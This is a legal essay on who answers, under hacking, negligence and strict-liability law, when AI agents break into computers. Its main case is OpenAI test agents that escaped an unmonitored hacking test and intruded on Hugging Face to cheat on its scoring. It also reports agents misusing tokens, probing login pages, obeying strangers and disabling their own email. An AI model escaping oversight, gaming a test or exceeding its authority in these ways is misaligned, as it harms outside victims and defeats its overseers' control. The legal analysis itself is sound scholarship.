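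A manager who knew these figures and approved the whole programme without changing anything would therefore be practically certain that a model would break into somebody's computers. It is hard to say whether that counts as knowing about any particular break-in. Criminal law does not normally treat someone who builds many skyscrapers as knowingly killing workers, even if accident statistics make some deaths almost inevitable. But the builder has a useful purpose and takes precautions, and a developer that had changed nothing could not claim to have taken precautions. Anthropic and OpenAI did change their testing, so the old rate is a poor guide to their later tests.

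Another problem with Kajunju's argument is that the main offence uses the word "intentionally", which replaced "knowingly" in 1986. The Senate committee that proposed the change explained that the conduct or result must be the person's "conscious objective". A developer who is nearly certain that a model will break in somewhere may therefore lack the required intent if they would much prefer that it did not.

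Knowledge inside a large company is also scattered among its employees. At OpenAI, the leaders who handled the server outage in July reportedly did not know about the message board that other staff had already noticed. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), which concerned a bank's failure to report large cash withdrawals, a federal appeals court allowed a jury to combine what different employees knew. Combining what OpenAI's employees knew would show that the company knew its agents could escape, but not that anyone intended them to attack Hugging Face. Courts have been more reluctant to combine different employees' states of mind to establish intent.

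Repeated incidents are more useful as evidence in a negligence case, where Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes that frequent incidents would make later ones easier to call foreseeable. Under the CFAA, a developer's experience with earlier break-ins would probably not establish guilt without further evidence, such as an internal message showing that the developer was willing to accept another one.

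### British and European law

Britain's Computer Misuse Act is wider than the CFAA in one respect. Under section 1, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure unauthorised access to a program or data. The intent need not be directed at any particular computer. Starting an AI agent causes a computer to perform a function, so a criminal who does so with that intent could be guilty as soon as the agent starts, even if it never gains access.

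The British Act has the same difficulty with accidents as the American one. Section 1 requires the person to know that the intended access is unauthorised. Section 3 covers people who cause an act as well as those who perform it, and Parliament extended it in 2006 to recklessness about impairing a computer, but the person must still know that the act is unauthorised. A more serious offence, which covers damage to such things as human welfare or national security, also requires this knowledge. These offences would be hard to apply to the staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, whose test agents misused a token and outside services in July 2026, for the same reason that the CFAA is hard to apply to OpenAI's staff.

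European rules on company liability come closer to covering such a break-in. Article 12 of the Budapest Convention requires states to make a company liable when a lack of supervision or control by someone in a leading position has made a computer offence possible. Article 10 of EU Directive 2013/40, on attacks against information systems, contains a similar rule. Running hacking tests without reasoning monitors can fairly be called a failure to supervise.

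However, both provisions assume that someone under the company's authority committed an offence. The convention specifies a "natural person", meaning a human being. The directive says only "a person", but its hacking offences require intention, and nothing in it suggests that software can be a person. A company can therefore be liable for failing to supervise an employee who hacks, but probably not for failing to supervise an AI agent that does.

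The offence must also be for the company's benefit. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on OpenAI's test, which made the test less useful to OpenAI. A shipping company whose agent moved its containers up the queue would find it much harder to deny that it had benefited.

Britain has gone further with some other crimes, including fraud. Since September 2025, a large organisation has been liable if an employee or other associate commits fraud for its benefit and the organisation lacked reasonable procedures to prevent it. Prosecutors do not need to prove that its managers knew. Parliament could create a similar offence for hacking, but the fraud law still requires a crime by an associate. The hacking offence would have to cover the break-in itself, even if no associate had committed a crime.

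### Should Congress change the statute?

*Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that AI agents are testing hacking law's assumption of human intent and that Congress may need to act. On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

As 葉 describes it, the bill would make developers criminally and civilly liable if they failed to use reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew or should have known that their agents could hack. Operators would be liable if they knew their agents would recklessly cause hacking damage or loss. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases against both. Murphy has said executives could go to prison.

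The developer's provision would remove the main obstacle in the Hugging Face case, which is the need to prove that OpenAI intended the intrusion. OpenAI knew that its models could hack, because it was measuring how well they did it. The same is true of every developer that tests for hacking ability, so in practice liability would depend almost entirely on whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable.

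That is a large change for a criminal statute. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, and negligence is generally not enough for criminal punishment. The meaning of "reasonable safeguards" would also matter a great deal for safety testing, because testers sometimes deliberately switch off a model's refusals to find out how dangerous it could be. A sensible court would consider whether the test was properly isolated from the internet and monitored, but a cautious company might still test less. Developers of open-weight models would face a different problem, since other people can remove the safeguards after release.

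The operator's provision is less clear. If it requires the operator to know that the agent will cause damage, it would exclude most accidents. Two days before the announcement, according to Roll Call, Hawley described a plan that would make users liable for reckless deployment, which is considerably broader. Under that version, a shipping company that saw its agent probing login pages and ignored the danger could be liable for the forty ports.

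Bailey doubts that an amendment would help much, since laws like the CFAA are supposed to be technology-neutral. Many Republicans object to new AI regulation because they fear it would help China. At the White House on 29 September, AI executives signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding". Supporters of legislation can reply that OpenAI and Anthropic already had strong reasons to keep their models away from strangers' computers and still failed. The prospect of prosecution would also give individual managers a reason to delay a risky test when their company is in a hurry.

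A narrower amendment could meet some of the objections. Congress could make it an offence to run an automated system that enters other people's computers without authorisation, if the person running it consciously ignored a serious and unjustified risk that it would do so. This wording would cover AI agents, worms and future automated systems alike. Prosecutors would have a plausible case against a company that restarted its tests after seeing its agents escape, though they would still have to show that the managers who restarted them had understood the risk. The offence would not cover a small business that had no idea its new AI assistant could break into computers.

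Either version could apply only to future conduct, since the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. The choice between them depends largely on how much one worries about companies that avoid learning about risks. An offence of recklessness punishes only people who noticed the risk, so a developer could make a conviction less likely by keeping fewer records and asking its engineers fewer questions. The Hawley–Murphy wording avoids this by including what a developer should have known, but it could send someone to prison for a danger they never thought of.

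## Who should answer when the attacker has no legal mind?

The law treats an AI agent as property. Nobody can sue it or charge it with a crime, as Mukherjee and Chang explain in *Operational Agency* (2026), so some person or company has to answer for what it does. Amending the hacking statute is one way to decide who, and legal scholars have suggested several others. Some proposals treat the AI as something familiar, such as a tool or an employee, while others would give it a new legal status of its own.

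### The AI as an instrument

A man who sends a small child to steal a wallet is guilty of the theft, because the child is legally his "innocent agent". This doctrine covers anyone who commits a crime through somebody without a guilty mind, and it extends easily to software, which also lacks a guilty mind.

The doctrine treats the agent's acts as those of the person behind it, but it does not establish that the person intended them. A prosecutor would still have to prove that someone at OpenAI intended the Hugging Face break-in, so on this view probably nobody would be guilty of hacking. If OpenAI had to answer for anything, it would be its own carelessness with a dangerous tool.

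Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers the reverse case, in which an AI agent uses a person to commit a crime. AI agents can now hire people through online labour platforms, including RentAHuman, an experimental site made for this purpose. An agent trying to get into a company's network might pay a courier to plug a device into a computer in the lobby and tell him it was for the printer. The courier would be the innocent agent of a machine that cannot be guilty. Krook would hold users and hired workers liable without proof of fault for risks that are common knowledge, and would make it an offence to knowingly bypass an AI's safeguards. Krook would also make developers strictly liable for some kinds of harm to the public. Strict liability seems harsh on the courier, who may know less about the plan than anyone else involved.

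### The AI as an employee

Employers generally have to pay for torts their employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer took every care. Lawyers call this respondeat superior, Latin for "let the superior answer". Several scholars would apply it to AI agents. Roman law provides an old precedent for making someone answer for a worker who is not a legal person. According to Mukherjee and Chang, a master was fully liable for deals he had ordered a slave to make, but liable for other deals only up to the value of the fund he had given the slave to manage.

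If a court treated the agents as employees, OpenAI would have to compensate Hugging Face for any tort that human employees would have committed by doing the same things. Hugging Face would not have to show that any manager was careless. A court has more freedom to substitute employees for agents, as Paul Ohm does, in a claim for damages than in a prosecution.

OpenAI would probably argue that the agents were acting outside the work it gave them. Employers are usually liable when employees do their jobs in a forbidden way, but not when employees pursue their own ends. The agents broke their instructions, but they did so to get a good result on the task OpenAI had set them. They were more like a salesman who bribes a customer to meet his target than one who commits a crime unrelated to his job.

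The doctrine also applies to companies in criminal law, but it is less effective there because it requires an employee with a guilty mind. In a hypothetical from a legal analysis on Mondaq, a struggling hospital tells an AI agent to maximise its income without breaking the law. After a few months, the agent starts sending the government false billing codes. A human clerk who did this knowingly would be committing health care fraud, but in this case no human knew the codes were false.

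Prosecutors could not simply charge the hospital's managers instead, because constitutional due process generally forbids punishing people for acts they were not personally to blame for. Courts make a narrow exception for company officers, who can be convicted of misdemeanours under the federal food and drug statute without proof of a guilty mind. The same analysis suggests that legislatures could extend this exception to AI agents. Executives might then get criminal records for break-ins they knew nothing about.

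### Judging people by objective standards

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, worry that companies could escape liability by using AI for work that people used to do. Where the law requires intent, nobody might be liable for what an AI program does, because the program has none. They propose that courts presume, where necessary, that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They also want courts to ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program behaved reasonably, even where a human who did the same thing directly would be liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or purposely.

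Under this approach, OpenAI would be liable if it had run its tests unreasonably. Hugging Face would have to show what a careful developer would have done, and could point to the reasoning monitors that OpenAI had not used. OpenAI could reply that nobody can measure hacking ability with a model that refuses to hack. That is a fair defence of reducing the refusals but not of leaving the monitors off, because a model can show what it can do while its reasoning is monitored.

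Ayres and Balkin justify the lower standard by arguing that an AI program has no freedom for the law to protect. They say the law looks into what a defendant actually thought largely to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), for example, the Supreme Court required proof that a man prosecuted for online threats had some awareness of how others would take his words, because people might otherwise be afraid to speak.

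The argument is convincing for damages, and both of its examples, defamation and copyright, are mainly civil matters. It is much weaker for prison sentences. An engineer convicted of hacking because her tests were unreasonable would lose her freedom, and her colleagues might abandon useful research for fear of being imprisoned too.

### Legal duties for the AI

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, would put legal duties directly on AI agents. They call an agent a "legal actor" if the law treats its actions as its own and gives it duties. A legal actor need not have rights, just as young children and, in some countries, rivers have legal rights but few or no duties. To the objection that AI is only a tool, they reply that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it, and could retract its own blade, it would be reasonable to require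 it to do so.

Developers would have to design agents that refuse to break important laws, even when their owners tell them to. To decide whether an agent had broken a law that requires knowledge or intent, a court could look at the agent's instructions, its training, the information it received and its written reasoning. If the court still couldn't decide, it could ask whether a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm.

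The transcripts from the Hugging Face case would be useful evidence here. But O'Keefe and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its decision, so a transcript with no sign of a guilty state of mind does not prove there wasn't one.

Even if a court found that the agents had broken the law, they would have nothing to pay with. OpenAI would be liable for building or using agents that did not follow the law, and what had to be proved would depend on the duty the legislature chose. O'Keefe and colleagues' examples range from a duty of reasonable care for developers to strict liability for anyone who makes such an agent available to others. Strict liability would discourage safety testing, as the Hawley–Murphy bill might, unless the legislature exempted properly isolated tests.

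Law-following agents would also have to work out what the law requires. One suggestion is that they predict how a court would rule. This would sometimes be difficult in hacking law, because American judges have disagreed for years about what "authorisation" means, but there was little room for doubt about breaking into Hugging Face.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, think the law can get most of these benefits without changing AI's legal status. They treat whether an AI is a legal person as a separate question from whose conduct its actions count as. They also propose factors for deciding when to treat those actions as intentional for a specific legal purpose. A court that took this approach might find, in a damages claim, that OpenAI's agents had entered Hugging Face's systems intentionally, but decline to find the same in a criminal trial.

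### Punishing the AI

A few scholars have argued that the criminal law should punish AI systems themselves. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, take the idea seriously but reject it. They focus on what they call Hard AI Crimes, in which a machine does something that would be a crime if a human did it, and no identifiable person is criminally at fault. The Hugging Face incident might qualify, since the people involved are known but may not have committed any hacking offence.

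Abbott and Sarch argue that an AI could meet a workable legal test of intention. People who intend a result watch for signs of success or failure and adjust their actions to make the result more likely. A court could ask whether an AI did the same. The persistence of the agents that attacked Hugging Face suggests they would meet this test.

On this theory, punishing an AI would express society's condemnation and might deter its developers and owners, who would lose a valuable system. But fining them would deter them more directly. Punishment might also require giving AI some form of legal personhood, and Abbott and Sarch fear that AI would then gradually acquire rights, as corporations have done. They add that people might come to trust machines too much if the law treated machines like members of society.

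Deciding what to punish in the Hugging Face case would also be hard. Hundreds of agents joined the attack and others refused, but many of them were copies of the same model. Deleting that model would destroy the copies that refused as well. It would also do OpenAI little harm, because the company had better models by December.

Abbott and Sarch prefer new offences for people who negligently design, test or operate AI. They would also make a "Responsible Person" answerable for each system. For a commercial product, this would be the manufacturer or supplier. For any other system, it would be the owner, or the developer if there was no owner, or the user if nobody could identify the developer. OpenAI would be the Responsible Person for the models that attacked Hugging Face, and prosecutors would have to prove that it had negligently or recklessly failed to supervise them. Senators Hawley and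 Murphy proposed something close to this seven years later.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. As Krook summarises the argument, manufacturers traditionally answer for their products because they control how the products work. But a machine that learns may do things its manufacturer could not have foreseen, so society must either ban such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do.

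In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher described a "retribution gap". People who suffer a serious wrong often want someone punished, and compensation does not satisfy that wish. A machine is not a fitting target for punishment, and the people who made it may not deserve any, so there is a danger that the public will demand a scapegoat.

In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the backup driver instead. She had been distracted by a streaming device, so she was not purely a scapegoat, but Mukherjee and Chang see a wider risk that blame will fall on the nearest human, however little control that person had.

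One reply to both arguments is that a developer who knowingly takes a risk is responsible for the result, even if the machine's exact behaviour surprises them. The law already accepts this reasoning for animals. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* recounts the case of Marjorie Knoller, whose two large dogs killed a neighbour. The dogs had threatened people or other dogs or got out of control about thirty times, and several people had warned her, but she continued to walk them unmuzzled. She could not have known whom they would attack or when, but a jury convicted her of second-degree murder. The California Supreme Court later held that she was guilty of that crime only if she had known she was endangering someone's life.

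A company that was warned of a danger is not always convicted. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in a Pinto killed three people, and alleged that executives had known about the design flaw. The jury acquitted the company.

OpenAI restarted its tests after its agents had escaped, so its position was more like Knoller's than that of Matthias's surprised manufacturer. But its warnings were mostly about escapes and were spread among different employees, whereas Knoller had seen her dogs' behaviour herself.

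Even so, the reply largely works for Hugging Face. People decided to run those tests without monitors, and it is reasonable to blame them for it. They are harder to punish than Knoller because the CFAA, unlike California's murder law, has no offence of consciously taking such a risk.

The gap would be more real if an agent escaped from a well-isolated, closely watched test in a way no expert had thought possible. Perhaps nobody would then deserve blame, as with many other accidents. The victim would still need compensation, but it would be wrong to punish somebody just because people were angry.

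### Many makers, or no known operator

The Hugging Face case is easy in one respect, because OpenAI both built the models and ran the tests. Suppose instead that the shipping company in the port case bought its agent from a small software firm, which had combined one company's model with another's browsing tool. Or suppose that a stranger copied an open-weight model, set it running on rented servers and vanished, and the model kept breaking into companies. The table shows whom each proposal would hold responsible.

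| Proposal | Agent made from several firms' parts | Copied model with no known operator |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | Anyone who intended the break-in | The missing operator |
| Employee | The shipping company | The missing operator |
| Objective standards | Each firm that was careless in its own role | Perhaps the original developer, if the misuse was foreseeable |
| Law-following AI | The firms on which the statute puts a duty | The original developer, or a host that knowingly keeps the agent running |
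| Punishing the AI | The agent, although other customers may use the same model | The agent, if the authorities can find every copy |

When an agent has many makers, Ayres and Balkin would divide the duties among them by role, much as product law does with the makers of components. To work out who did what, Mukherjee and Chang treat the AI's observable features as evidence about the people behind it. They use the goals it pursued as evidence of intent, its predictions as evidence of foresight, and its safeguards as evidence of care. A court would then draw a graph connecting each company and program to the harm. In the port case, the graph might show that the model's developer had warned customers about its tendency to probe login pages, and that the software firm had switched off a step requiring human approval. Most of the blame would then fall on the software firm. The court would still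 have to decide how much care each company owed, which is often the main dispute.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, responds to the year's break-ins with a simpler principle, that whoever accepts another party's output and acts on it is responsible for doing so. A language model only returns text, and the agent software controls whether the suggested actions are carried out. Responsibility therefore shifts from the model's developer to the firm that assembled the agent, then to the agent's owner and finally to the user. This rule is easy to apply but probably too lenient on the developer, which may be the only company able to find and correct a dangerous tendency in the model.

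Sometimes none of the companies will have been careless. Abbott and Sarch imagine two expert programmers whose separate contributions to a self-driving car interact unforeseeably, causing it to deliberately hit people in striped shirts. Neither programmer would be criminally liable. The employee approach could still compensate victims, because an employer pays even when it was not at fault.

A copied model is a harder case. If the only difficulty is that police cannot find the person who started it, the same problem already arises with ordinary computer viruses. Abbott and Sarch concede that their order of Responsible Persons fails for a non-commercial AI with no owner, no identifiable developer and no user, a case they thought might be only hypothetical. Open-weight models have made it easier for an operator to disappear, although the original developer is usually known. Making that developer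 answer for every copy would be hard to justify, particularly if other people had removed the safeguards. The case for liability is stronger if the developer released the weights without considering an obvious danger.

Making the AI a legal person would not help much. Shruti Rajagopalan, whose paper is excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), observes that corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all acted legally through human officeholders. Courts can question, prosecute and replace these people, but an abandoned AI agent has nobody to appear for it in court.

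O'Keefe and colleagues are more useful here because some of the measures they propose do not depend on finding the operator. Chip makers could design AI chips that run only agents certified as law-following, and other agents could refuse to deal with any that lacked a certificate. This system would be hard to build and would need wide international support. A more modest rule against knowingly possessing a lawless agent might apply to a cloud company that learned it was hosting one and did nothing.

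The authorities can also stop a machine without deciding whether it is guilty. In 2015 Swiss police seized the Random Darknet Shopper, an art project in which a program spent $100 in Bitcoin each week on an online market. It had bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The police later returned the program to its creators and kept only the Ecstasy.

Seizing a machine does not help its victims. Abbott and Sarch suggest compensating them through a fund like the American scheme for people injured by vaccines. That scheme uses money from a tax on vaccines and pays people without proof of fault. If nobody can find the operator and the developer took reasonable care, such a fund may be the victims' only realistic source of compensation apart from their own insurance.

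## Can civil liability reach a harm that nobody foresaw?

No compensation fund like the American vaccine scheme exists for AI, so the victim of an AI break-in usually has to sue. The most likely claim is negligence, which requires no proof of intent but depends on what the defendant should have foreseen. Courts have hardly begun to apply it to AI agents. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic itself has warned that liability for autonomous AI is an open legal question.

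### What the victim has to prove

In California, a claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused an injury, and that damage resulted. To prove causation, the claimant must show that the breach in fact contributed to the injury and that the connection was close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. Lawyers call the second requirement proximate cause.

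The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI liability, works through a hypothetical case in which a software company skips recommended safety checks and never properly tests how its navigation system handles construction zones. A car using the system comes to an unmarked road closure, accelerates and severely injures a pedestrian. The company owed the public a duty of care and breached it by testing inadequately. Proximate cause is easy to show because any navigation system will eventually encounter a closed road.

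Hugging Face could follow the same steps if it changed its mind about suing. OpenAI would have trouble denying that it owed a duty, because it ran the tests itself. The best evidence of a breach is that it left its monitors off and resumed testing after its agents had escaped. To show causation, Hugging Face could cite OpenAI's finding that its current monitors would have raised an alert in time. OpenAI could reply that an alert might have changed nothing, since its on-call staff let a test continue after an alert in June, but it would then be admitting another failure. The harder arguments would be about proximate cause and which losses the law compensates.

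### The kind of harm and the way it happens

In November 1958, Post Office workers in Edinburgh went on a tea break and left an open manhole unattended, under a canvas shelter with paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore, and one of the lamps fell down the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, and the younger boy, who was eight, fell in and was severely burned. Nobody could reasonably have expected the explosion, but in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) the House of Lords held the Post Office responsible, because burns were an obviously foreseeable kind of injury to a child playing with a paraffin lamp.

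The Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, set a different limit on liability in the *Wagon Mound* cases. In 1951 engineers on a ship of that name carelessly let furnace oil spill into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were working, molten metal ignited some floating rubbish, and the burning oil badly damaged the wharf. The wharf's owners sued and lost in 1961. The Privy Council accepted the trial judge's finding that the defendants could not have known that furnace oil would burn on water. The defendants could have foreseen that oil would foul the wharf, but fire was a different kind of damage.

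Five years later, the owners of two ships damaged in the same fire won. Their evidence suggested that the engineer should have known there was a small chance of fire. Since he could have stopped the spill at no cost, the Privy Council held that a reasonable person would not have ignored even a small chance. The wharf's owners had good reason not to argue that the fire was foreseeable. Their own welders should then have foreseen it too, which would have defeated their claim under the local law of the time. Whether a harm counts as foreseeable can therefore depend on who is suing and what evidence it helps them to present.

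A defendant may also escape liability because it could not have foreseen danger to the person who was hurt. In 1924 railway guards in New York helped a man onto a moving train and knocked a parcel from his arms. The parcel looked harmless but contained fireworks, which exploded. Some scales at the other end of the platform fell over and injured Helen Palsgraf. In *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), New York's highest court ruled against her four to three. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that if the guards had been careless, it was only towards the man with the parcel. Judge William Andrews dissented, arguing that people owe everyone a duty not to create unreasonable danger, and that where liability stops is a matter of "practical politics".

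Hugging Face has a stronger claim than Palsgraf did, because a developer that lets hacking agents reach the internet can foresee that they may attack a connected company, even if it can't predict which one. The company that Claude Opus 4.7 attacked has an even stronger claim, because anyone checking whether the fictional target's name was already in use would probably have found the company.

### How broadly should a court describe an AI intrusion?

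The same break-in can look foreseeable or unforeseeable depending on how much detail the description includes:

| Description of the harm to Hugging Face | Who could have foreseen it in early July 2026? |
|---|---|
| Agents combine exposed credentials with unknown flaws to find out how a test is scored | Nobody |
| AI agents escape from a hacking test and break into an outside company | Probably OpenAI, given what some of its staff had seen |
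| A hacking program gets into computers its author did not mean it to reach | Any security engineer |
| Software harms a stranger | Everybody |

Under the first description no defendant would ever be liable, since every accident is unique in its details, while under the last, foreseeability would not limit liability at all. Courts have been inconsistent about how detailed the description should be. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker knocked a cover into a bath of molten chemicals, and a minute or two later an unexpected reaction made the liquid erupt and burn a man nearby. The English Court of Appeal held that a splash was foreseeable but an eruption was not, although a splash would have burned him too. That decision is hard to reconcile with *Hughes*.

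A better method is to ask what the missing precaution was for. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. A careful developer isolates and monitors a hacking test mainly to stop the agents from attacking outside computers. Such an attack is therefore the harm the developer should have prevented, whatever route the agents took. This supports the second or third description, and Hugging Face would probably succeed on this point under either one.

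Blycha, Myint and colleagues argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that because liability depends on whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk, and a defendant cannot use it as a defence. That seems right for an agent that might exceed its instructions and break into a computer system. But if unpredictability made every consequence foreseeable, a developer would be liable for kinds of harm that no expert had imagined, and the first *Wagon Mound* decision rejected such liability.

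It is debatable how much developers should have foreseen from the public evidence available before July. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports on two weeks in early 2026 when twenty researchers tested AI agents that had email accounts and control of their own machines. The agents obeyed strangers, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions, and one disabled its own email program to try to protect a secret. These actions mostly harmed the agents' owners and their systems. The results made it foreseeable that an agent would exceed its authority, but they are weaker evidence that one would attack an unrelated company.

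OpenAI had more specific warnings. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the intrusion. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. However, the complaint's introduction doesn't date these incidents, and any that happened after the intrusion could not have been warnings of it.

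Since July, it has been hard for developers to claim surprise. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), published nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, already advised clients that the issue was "not if an agent will go rogue" but when. The shipping company in the port case would find it harder to call its agent's behaviour unforeseeable in December 2026 than a year earlier.

### How much care is enough?

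Foreseeing a risk does not oblige anyone to take every possible precaution. In 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand proposed a way to decide whether its owner should have kept someone on board. A precaution is due if

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Judges sometimes use the formula as a guide, but they usually tell juries only to consider what a reasonable person would have done.

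Suppose a break-in during testing would cause $10 million of harm to outsiders. Before any incident, a reasonable developer might put the chance at one in a thousand per year. After a first incident, the same developer might put it at one in ten. Suppose also that turning on existing monitors would cost $5,000 a year and isolating the test network would cost $400,000, and that either precaution alone would prevent nine out of ten break-ins. The expected saving from either is 90% of P × L:

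| Precaution | Cost | Saving before first incident | Saving after first incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on existing monitors | $5,000 | $9,000 | $900,000 |
| Isolate the test network | $400,000 | $9,000 | $900,000 |

On these invented numbers, a developer that uses neither monitors nor isolation is careless from the start, because it should at least turn on the monitors. This resembles the second *Wagon Mound* case, in which even a small risk was not worth taking because it was so easy to avoid. The expensive isolation becomes worthwhile only after the first incident, which changes the probability of harm but not the cost of isolation or the possible loss. If the monitors are already on, however, isolation would prevent only nine-tenths of the remaining risk, saving $90,000, and would not be required unless the possible loss were several times larger.

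An incident at one developer can warn others of the risk. Once OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, every developer running hacking tests had reason to raise its estimate of the risk. AISI's staff began their test after that disclosure, so they could not claim they had no warning.

P is the probability that a reasonable developer would have estimated before the accident. People who know that an accident happened tend to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. If nobody could have imagined the harm, P is effectively zero and the formula requires no precautions. But a developer may also have a duty to look for dangers, which has its own cost. Paying engineers to try to escape from a test network before putting agents in it is cheap compared with the harm that a hole in the network could cause.

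A developer may also argue that it did what everyone else in the industry did. Hand rejected this argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost barges of coal in a storm off the New Jersey coast in 1928. Neither had a working radio, so their captains missed weather forecasts that would have persuaded them to take shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Hand held the owners liable because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Industry custom is evidence of reasonable care, but the court decides what care was required.

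*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports a similar argument from an OpenAI spokesperson, who said California's suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. If no lab knows how to train a model that never exceeds its instructions, a court should not call OpenAI careless for failing to do so. But Hugging Face's best argument is about monitoring, which was new and available, like the tug owners' radios.

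### Obstacles to compensation

When a criminal uses a company's model to attack someone, the company can argue that the criminal caused the harm. Courts often accept this argument, but not when the crime is what the defendant should have guarded against. In 1962 three officers took a group of young offenders to work on an island in Poole Harbour. The officers allegedly went to bed and left the group unsupervised, and seven of the offenders took a yacht and damaged another. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970), the House of Lords held that the officers could owe the damaged yacht's owner a duty of care, because stealing a boat was an obvious way to escape the island.

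A developer resembles those officers if it can see a customer using its closed model to attack companies and does nothing. A developer that has released a model's weights no longer has control over the people who use it, so a victim would have to argue that the release itself was careless. The Hugging Face case is simpler than either because it involved no outside criminal.

The victim's loss also has to be of a kind that negligence law compensates. Courts in the United States and England generally refuse compensation for purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not follow from injury to the claimant's body or property. A gas leak that began near Los Angeles in 2015 drove thousands of people from their homes for months, and local businesses lost customers. The California Supreme Court held in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) that the businesses could not recover their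 lost income in negligence. In the port case, the owners of the spoiled medicines could claim because their goods were ruined, but an importer whose toys arrived undamaged after Christmas probably could not.

Hugging Face would fall in between. It had to pay for a clean-up, but nothing was physically damaged, and courts have disagreed about whether corrupted data is damaged property. The CFAA avoids this problem by counting the cost of responding to an attack as a loss, but only for claimants who can prove intent.

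Proof is another obstacle. A lawsuit can force a developer to disclose its records, but a victim needs some facts to start one, including the identity of the attacker. Even a state can struggle to get records. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications.

A successful claimant may then find that the defendant cannot pay. A start-up with $50 million in assets can lose at most $50 million, whether its agents do $100 million of harm or $10 billion, so the larger danger gives it no further financial reason to be careful. Insurance helps only up to a point. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a lawsuit by four advocacy groups against five AI companies, says Anthropic warned in a securities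 filing that a catastrophic AI incident could do so much harm that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover it.

### Liability without fault

Strict liability relieves victims of having to prove carelessness, but its older forms often still require that the harm was foreseeable. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir had burst into a neighbour's coal mine, and English judges ruled that people who bring something dangerous onto their land must pay for the harm it does if it escapes. More than a century later, a water company relied on this rule against a tannery whose spilled solvent had seeped into the ground and polluted a well more than a mile away. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), the House of Lords held that the tannery did not have to pay, because nobody at the time of the spills could have foreseen damage of that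 kind.

American law applies strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting. Under the Restatement (Third), the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Testing the hacking abilities of advanced models is not in common use, because few organisations do it.

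It is less clear that the risk remains high when developers take reasonable care. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to impose strict liability on a manufacturer whose toxic chemical had leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Careful handling would have prevented the leak, so the court thought ordinary negligence law was enough. OpenAI could make the same argument about monitoring and isolation, but it would be conceding that effective precautions were available. If newer models can escape even from the best test environments, the argument for strict liability will be much stronger. Even then, strict liability would cover only "physical harm", which means injury to people or tangible property and would exclude most of what happened to Hugging Face.

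The law on wild animals is closer to what a victim needs. A person who keeps a tiger is strictly liable if it mauls someone, however strong its cage was. An earlier version of the Restatement applied this rule even when a third person's unexpected carelessness had let the animal out, so an unforeseeable escape is no defence. But the harm must come from what makes the animal dangerous, so a visitor who trips over a sleeping tiger has to prove negligence. Under the traditional rule for dogs, an owner is strictly liable only if they know or have reason to know that the particular dog is dangerous, though many American states have replaced this rule by statute.

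An experimental model that its developer has made more willing to hack is like the tiger, because everyone involved knows what it can do. An ordinary office assistant built on the same model is like the dog, and its first break-in would put the owner on notice of the danger. But judges would probably leave it to legislatures to extend a rule about animals to software, and the modern rule covers only physical harm.

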